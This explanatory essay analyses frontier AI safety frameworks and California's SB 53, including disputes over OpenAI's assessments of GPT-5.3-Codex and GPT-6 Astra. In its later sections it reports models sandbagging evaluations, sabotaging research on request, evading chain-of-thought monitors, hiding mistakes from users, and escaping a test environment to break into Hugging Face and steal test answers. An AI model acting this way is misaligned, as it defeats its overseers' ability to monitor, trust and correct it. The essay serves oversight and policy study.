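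If the doubt persists, a developer can make the safeguards permanent for all its advanced models, stop testing for the lower threshold and spend the money on tests for the next one. But the same doubt can arise at the next threshold, as Anthropic's increasingly uncertain judgements about novel weapons suggest.

### The cost to legitimate users

Safeguards on a model that may not need them still inconvenience the people who use it. OpenAI warned in *Path to Astra* that its extra checks would sometimes slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work and long tasks with no obvious connection to hacking. Users of some products can review a paused action and continue, but for developers who use Astra through its API, the task stops. Anthropic also accepted that the ASL-3 classifiers might occasionally block harmless questions.

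Even an accurate filter can affect many more honest users than attackers. Suppose a model receives 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are malicious, and the filter wrongly blocks one harmless request in 1,000. The filter will block about 10,000 harmless requests a day to stop at most 100 malicious ones. That may still be worthwhile if one of the 100 could lead to a catastrophe.

As with untested chemicals, caution about one option can leave people with a worse one. A security team that can't use Astra to find a flaw may discover it only when an attacker exploits it. Narrow safeguards and access for vetted users reduce this problem. Anthropic aimed its ASL-3 safeguards at extended help with weapons rather than single, widely available facts, and OpenAI planned to widen defenders' access after the first group of testers.

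### Who decides that doubt remains

Developers decide for themselves whether they can rule a capability out, and they lose money if they can't. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and an independent trust must also approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose. Even under the EU Code, the provider chooses its own criteria for acceptable risk, although it must justify them to the AI Office.

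GovAI, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, welcomes the regular risk reports in the rewritten policy but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. GovAI would rather a company be honest about its limits than make promises it won't keep, but worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, criticizes the rewrite more harshly, arguing that it broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions.

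Some judgement is unavoidable because a fixed pass mark soon becomes outdated. Outside reviewers can at least show where they would have judged differently, as METR did. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether the redactions affected METR's findings.

### Critics who want stricter rules

Some critics think these rules leave out most of the danger. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, examines five developers' frameworks from 2023 to early 2025. The paper is part of a series published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of catastrophe from advanced AI, but it gives the writers' own views, not the institute's.

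Collman and colleagues mainly object that developers treat what they have measured as what is true. A company might commit to safeguards for models that "pose" a severe risk, when it can only mean models it assesses as posing one. That commitment misses false negatives, the dangerous models that are assessed as safe. Collman and colleagues expect these to become more common as models learn to underperform in tests, which would make the results least reliable when the danger is greatest. A "cannot rule out" rule doesn't help, because it applies only when the developer has doubts, and a falsely reassuring result removes them.

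OpenAI's later commitment to treat one round of testing as a lower bound answers part of this criticism. It doesn't answer the objection that developers check a list of known risks without estimating the total risk, including risks nobody has thought of. Small chances of error add up across tests. If a model has ten dangerous capabilities, each tested separately with a 5% chance of being missed, and the errors are independent, the chance of missing at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

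Collman and colleagues also object when companies exclude a risk because they don't understand it. In its March 2025 policy, Anthropic left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because it said the capability was not yet well enough understood. Collman and colleagues argue that a company could reasonably exclude a risk by showing that its probability is below a stated level, but not by saying that it doesn't understand the risk.

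Collman and colleagues want developers to publish numerical estimates of the total risk, even if these are guesses, and to stop when the risk exceeds the expected benefits. They expect an honest estimate to show that current development is already too dangerous. Others would dispute any such number, but they consider that an advantage, because critics can argue with a published estimate. The EU Code partly follows this approach by requiring a provider to judge whether the overall systemic risk is acceptable, as well as each risk separately. However, the provider can express its risk estimates in words such as "moderate", which are much harder to add up than numbers.

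## Disputed cases: capabilities without a direct test or a published tier

OpenAI has a written rule for deciding which capabilities its main safety commitments cover, and one of its conditions is that somebody can measure the capability. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company fully tracks a capability only if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

- Plausible: OpenAI can trace a path from the capability to severe harm.
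- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost hundreds of billions of dollars.
- Net new: nobody could cause the same harm with existing tools, such as those available in 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people would suffer the harm at once, or nobody could feasibly put it right.

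Three areas meet all five criteria: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI calls these Tracked Categories. If a capability does not meet all five criteria but could still contribute to severe harm, OpenAI can make it a Research Category. The five Research Categories are long-range autonomy, autonomous replication, sandbagging, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological weapons. Long-range autonomy means carrying out a long series of actions, such as an entire cyberattack, without human direction.

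| | Tracked Category | Research Category |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | At every release the framework covers | No fixed schedule; OpenAI works on developing tests |
| Thresholds | High and Critical | None |
| Safeguards | Required before release at High, and during development at Critical | A list of "potential" responses |
| Publication | Results for each category at major releases | Summaries where feasible |

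If two capabilities could each kill 10,000 people but only one had a reliable test, OpenAI would have to run that test and couldn't release a model that reached the High threshold without adequate safeguards. For the other capability, it would only have to do research. OpenAI's commitments are therefore weaker for capabilities with less evidence, regardless of which capability is more dangerous.

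OpenAI's reasons are sensible but limited. Some of these capabilities need more study before anyone can measure them rigorously. Others do no direct harm but could weaken the safeguards against tracked risks. OpenAI moved autonomy and replication out of a tracked category because it thought its accounts of how they would lead to harm were too immature. A Research Category also keeps untested hazards on a public list, which is much better than not mentioning them.

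A developer can protect against a capability without measuring it. For example, if testers can't overcome sandbagging, OpenAI may, as a precautionary default, use a conservative upper bound on what the model could really do.

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi strongly objected to moving autonomy and replication, and pointed out that RepliBench, a benchmark of self-replication tasks, had come out that same week. Its release suggests that a judgment of "not yet measurable" can quickly become outdated, though a new benchmark meets OpenAI's criterion only if its results also track the potential for severe harm.

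Persuasion is on neither list. OpenAI decided that persuasion didn't fit the criteria and that many of its problems need society-wide solutions, so the company handles it through usage rules and investigations of misuse. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI appeared to be moving away from treating persuasion as a core risk.

These rules date from April 2025. According to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework because most of it dated from 2023 and no longer suited the systems it was building. It had apparently not published a new version by early December.

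### What California's law adds

OpenAI wrote these commitments voluntarily, but California can now penalise a developer for breaking its own rules. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish a report before they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model. Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* (2026) says the report covers the model's capabilities, intended uses and limitations, and the results of risk assessments. Brookings estimates that the law covers about five to eight companies.

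SB 53 concerns catastrophic risks, meaning more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. California's Attorney General can sue a company that breaks the law. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, according to *California's SB 53* by the Future of Privacy Forum.

Each company writes its own framework, so a vague sentence in that framework can decide whether the company has violated SB 53. A company also takes on less legal risk if it promises less. The law therefore does little to make developers commit to anything about a capability they can't measure, although it makes existing promises harder to ignore.

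ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions to detect broken promises. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, is more favourable. It presents the law as a first step that produces evidence for later rules, but it also recommends that California strengthen its system for evaluating and assessing models. Both disputes below began when a nonprofit watchdog, the Midas Project, compared OpenAI's promises with what the company had published.

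### GPT-5.3-Codex: autonomy assessed by proxy

When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026, it treated the model as High for cybersecurity because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached that level. The dispute is about which safeguards a High rating requires, and it concerns two neighbouring columns in the *Preparedness Framework*.

The first column describes the risk that a model able to get past OpenAI's technical controls could, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, compromise the company's ability to deal with every other risk. One entry in the second column requires large-scale internal deployment to have safeguards against misalignment, such as protection against a model that deceives its developers. That entry does not repeat the condition about autonomy.

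| Does the model have long-range autonomy? | Safeguards as the Midas Project reads the rule | Safeguards as OpenAI reads the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Required | Required |
| No | Required | Not required |
| Nobody can tell | Required | Depends on the default |

In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the report published with the model, OpenAI called its own wording "ambiguous". It said it had meant to require the safeguards only when High cyber capability and long-range autonomy occur together, and promised to make this clearer in future versions. OpenAI also acknowledged that it did not have "robust evaluations and thresholding for long-range autonomy" and had relied on proxies such as TerminalBench, which tests whether a model can complete tasks by typing commands into a computer.

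*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports the Midas Project's objections. The group argued that OpenAI had triggered the High threshold, apparently without putting the misalignment safeguards in place. It also argued that OpenAI couldn't definitively show that the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. If the rule was unclear, the group said, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

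OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law. A spokesperson said the model had completed the full testing process and "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities". The company based this conclusion on the proxy tests and the judgement of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, read the documents and didn't find them ambiguous.

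The text partly supports both readings. Safeguards exist to reduce risks, so it is natural to interpret the second column in light of the first. OpenAI's table of Research Categories also supports its reading, because it suggests a misalignment report when a model has long-range autonomy and is High in any tracked category. That would be unnecessary for hacking if a High rating were enough by itself. But the safeguard requirement has no condition attached, and at least one outside reader read it as unconditional when the framework came out. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* describes hacking as the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment. The Midas Project's reading seems more natural, but OpenAI's also seems to have some basis in the text.

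The evidence about autonomy was mixed too. GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 of 15 simulated attacks on computer networks, compared with 8 for GPT-5.2-Codex, and OpenAI thought this suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that GPT-5.3-Codex was still making progress on hard hacking tasks after 50 million tokens and tens of hours of analysis. But the model solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, an outside test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks under realistic constraints.

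Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that the model was very good at sabotaging AI research when told to. It scored 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.66 for GPT-5.2-Codex. Apollo warned that such gains may reduce confidence in safety arguments that rest mainly on a model's inability to do harm. OpenAI's case for doing without the extra safeguards rested partly on inability. But the tasks were short and the model was following instructions, so the score is not evidence of long-range autonomy.

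A register should therefore mark this capability "proxy only". "Not assessed" would be unfair because OpenAI did assess it, but the tests could not show that the capability is "absent".

OpenAI also treated one model's uncertain hacking ability as present and its uncertain autonomy as absent. This was partly because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's hacking tests, while autonomy had no threshold. A "cannot rule out" rule can't take effect if the developer hasn't decided what result would raise a doubt. Developers are most likely to leave this undecided for the capabilities that are hardest to measure.

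OpenAI could have fixed part of this problem without a better test. For example, it could have announced beforehand that it would treat autonomy as present in any model that scored above 60% on one proxy or worked usefully for ten hours on another. Those limits would be crude, and some harmless models would exceed them. But outsiders could have checked the result, and the company couldn't have chosen the standard after seeing the scores.

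OpenAI was already monitoring its staff's use of the model, but only after the fact. It acknowledged that such monitoring doesn't prevent harm well enough to meet the requirements of a formal report on internal deployment. If the Midas Project's reading was right, OpenAI needed a better safeguard before it used the model internally on a large scale.

### The Hugging Face breach

Five months later, in July 2026, OpenAI got much stronger evidence about the autonomy of its newer models. GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model escaped from an isolated test environment. They used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet, then broke into the AI company Hugging Face to steal the answers to a hacking test they were taking. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...*, reports that the models apparently operated independently for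 days. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said the model clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were now.

These were later models, so the breach doesn't show that OpenAI was wrong about GPT-5.3-Codex.

The breach didn't settle the models' risk level either. Johnston and Calvin thought the behaviour met the definition of Critical for hacking, and OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's questions about it. Johnston acknowledged that the wording left room for dispute. One part of the definition requires a model to find flaws "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the flaws used in the breach would qualify. OpenAI announced its doubts about Astra two weeks after Nolan's article.

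Monitoring was not running on the model that escaped. Constantin reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do. As with GPT-5.3-Codex, the level of protection depended on an estimate of the model's abilities, and this time the estimate was too low.

OpenAI then required stronger monitoring for reinforcement learning, a type of training, on any model at least as capable as Sol. The new system checks every token and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes. It adds about 20% to the computing required, which gives developers a reason to avoid it for models that don't need it. OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it now monitors all internal deployments that use tools. Whether a model has tools is easy to check, so this rule works even though long-range autonomy is hard to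 measure.

### GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra: the missing tiers

The second dispute concerns results that OpenAI did not publish. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its official framework under SB 53, covers hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Three of the four have tiers numbered 1 to 3.

*OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) reports the Midas Project's allegation that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times by September. OpenAI had published no tiers in any category for its major releases since May, which were the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July, and GPT-6 Astra in September. The system cards had no sections for the four categories. The Midas Project was most concerned about loss of control, because OpenAI's older framework does not assess it either.

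OpenAI again said it was confident it had complied. It told Nolan and Forlini that the *Preparedness Framework* "remains the foundation" of its approach, and that the newer document explains how its practices meet particular legal requirements. It had assessed all these models under the older framework and published the results.

In its newer framework, OpenAI does not plainly promise to publish a tier in every system card. It says that it estimates risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and that it publishes "details of these assessments" when a model launches. But SB 53 requires companies to publish the results of their risk assessments, and any tier OpenAI assigned would seem to be one of those results.

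The missing tier for hacking makes little difference because readers can work it out. Tier 3 is defined in almost the same words as Critical in the *Preparedness Framework*, and OpenAI had already announced that Astra was Critical. Readers can also work out the tiers for biological and chemical weapons, where High corresponds to Tier 2 and Critical to Tier 3. These capabilities were assessed but their tiers were not published, so the omission is more a documentation fault than a gap in knowledge.

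Readers can't make the same translation for loss of control. According to the framework, OpenAI currently estimates the severity and probability of this risk. The tiers describe how well a model works alone, deceives people and avoids detection. At Tier 2, a model does the work of a human expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade several kinds of monitoring, including checks on its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering.

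On that last point, OpenAI reported in its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra that models of this class could evade monitoring of their reasoning under adversarial conditions, largely in tests where the company had instructed them to try. It also found Astra less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions. Readers might see Tier 2 in these results, or they might argue that evading a monitor on request, perhaps mainly in tasks that need little reasoning, isn't "reliably" evading detection. A published tier would have shown which view OpenAI took.

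By OpenAI's account of its process, then, the company also assessed loss of control but didn't publish the result. This claim depends more on the company's word than the same claim about hacking does. OpenAI hasn't shown that it gave these three models a tier, and outsiders can't tell whether it withheld one or never assigned one.

Even if readers had learned that Astra was at Tier 2, they wouldn't have known which protections to expect. Nolan and Forlini report that each tier brings different mitigations, but in the framework OpenAI says only that it tailors its safeguards to a model's capability and deployment. Readers could, however, have compared Astra with the next model and disputed Astra's tier.

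### Categories with no settled tiers

OpenAI could not have published a tier for harmful manipulation because the framework has no tiers for it. The category has its own heading, but OpenAI describes its approach there as still "exploratory". The company estimates the severity and probability of the other three risks but is only beginning to work out how to assess this one. Manipulation was therefore not assessed, at least not in the way the framework describes for the other risks. Nolan and Forlini overstate the promise when they say OpenAI commits to assigning a tier in all four categories.

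OpenAI argues that monitoring after release suits manipulation better than testing before release. This is plausible for organised influence campaigns, which involve many accounts and show up in patterns of use, but less convincing for a model that changes one person's beliefs over a long private conversation. Monitoring also can't inform the decision to release a model, because its evidence comes afterwards. Still, the newer framework includes manipulation, as the EU Code requires, whereas the 2025 document left persuasion out.

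OpenAI describes its tiers for loss of control, other than those about AI self-improvement, as exploratory and warns that they may change substantially. If it moves the boundary of Tier 2, a later model that behaves the same way as Astra could receive a lower tier. OpenAI should therefore record the version of the framework beside each tier it assigns.

Nuclear weapons capability is unassessed, or not fully assessed, for a different reason. OpenAI explains that the expertise needed to build a nuclear weapon is classified, so nobody can fully study the risk outside a classified setting. It adds that fissile material and specialised equipment are very hard to get, which is a good reason to think an attack unlikely even if a model's knowledge is uncertain. OpenAI also tests whether its models refuse dangerous questions about weapons, but these tests don't measure their knowledge, because a refusal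 shows only that the safeguard worked.

The framework places nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons in one category, but its definitions of Tiers 2 and 3 mention only biological and chemical threats. If OpenAI rated a model at Tier 1 for the whole category, readers might think that it had tested the model's nuclear abilities and found them minor.

| Capability | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
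| Long-range autonomy, GPT-5.3-Codex | Assessed by proxy | Benchmark results and internal expert judgement |
| Hacking, GPT-6 Astra | Assessed, tier unpublished | Critical rating under the older framework |
| Loss of control, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra | Assessed by OpenAI's account, tier unpublished | Stated practice of estimating this risk; some test results for Astra |
| Harmful manipulation | Not assessed before release | No tiers and no settled method |
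| Nuclear weapons | Not fully assessed | Classified information; tests of refusals only |

Each status calls for a different remedy. OpenAI needs a better test for autonomy, and limits for its proxies until it has one. For hacking and loss of control, it can publish the tiers or admit that it never assigned them. It also needs a method for assessing manipulation. To assess nuclear weapons capabilities, it would have to work with a government that can let OpenAI's testers see classified information.

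### After the September allegation

Two days after Nolan and Forlini's article, OpenAI released a framework for investigating and disclosing cases in which its models behave in unexpected or unauthorised ways. The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* describes six reports published with the framework. In some cases, models had hidden mistakes from users or inserted instructions for future versions of themselves. The reports are direct evidence about loss of control, some of it unflattering to OpenAI. But OpenAI warned that individual cases don't show how often such behaviour occurs, so they can't be used to assign a risk tier.

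In its November account, OpenAI described new safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough) and a safety review before a model moves to the next stage of development or deployment. It also said it had held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Outsiders would learn more from a good safety case than from a number from 1 to 3, provided OpenAI publishes enough of it for them to check.

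The legal question is still open. In February the Attorney General's office told Nolan that it couldn't confirm or deny any investigation. If a court counted each of the three releases as one violation, the maximum penalty would be $3 million. That is 0.6% of $500 million, the annual revenue at which the law begins to apply to a large developer. The damage to OpenAI's reputation would probably matter more. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company has asked the state to amend SB 53 so that developers must monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. The amendment would address the failure behind the Hugging Face breach, but it wouldn't require a developer to publish a tier or to state that it has none.
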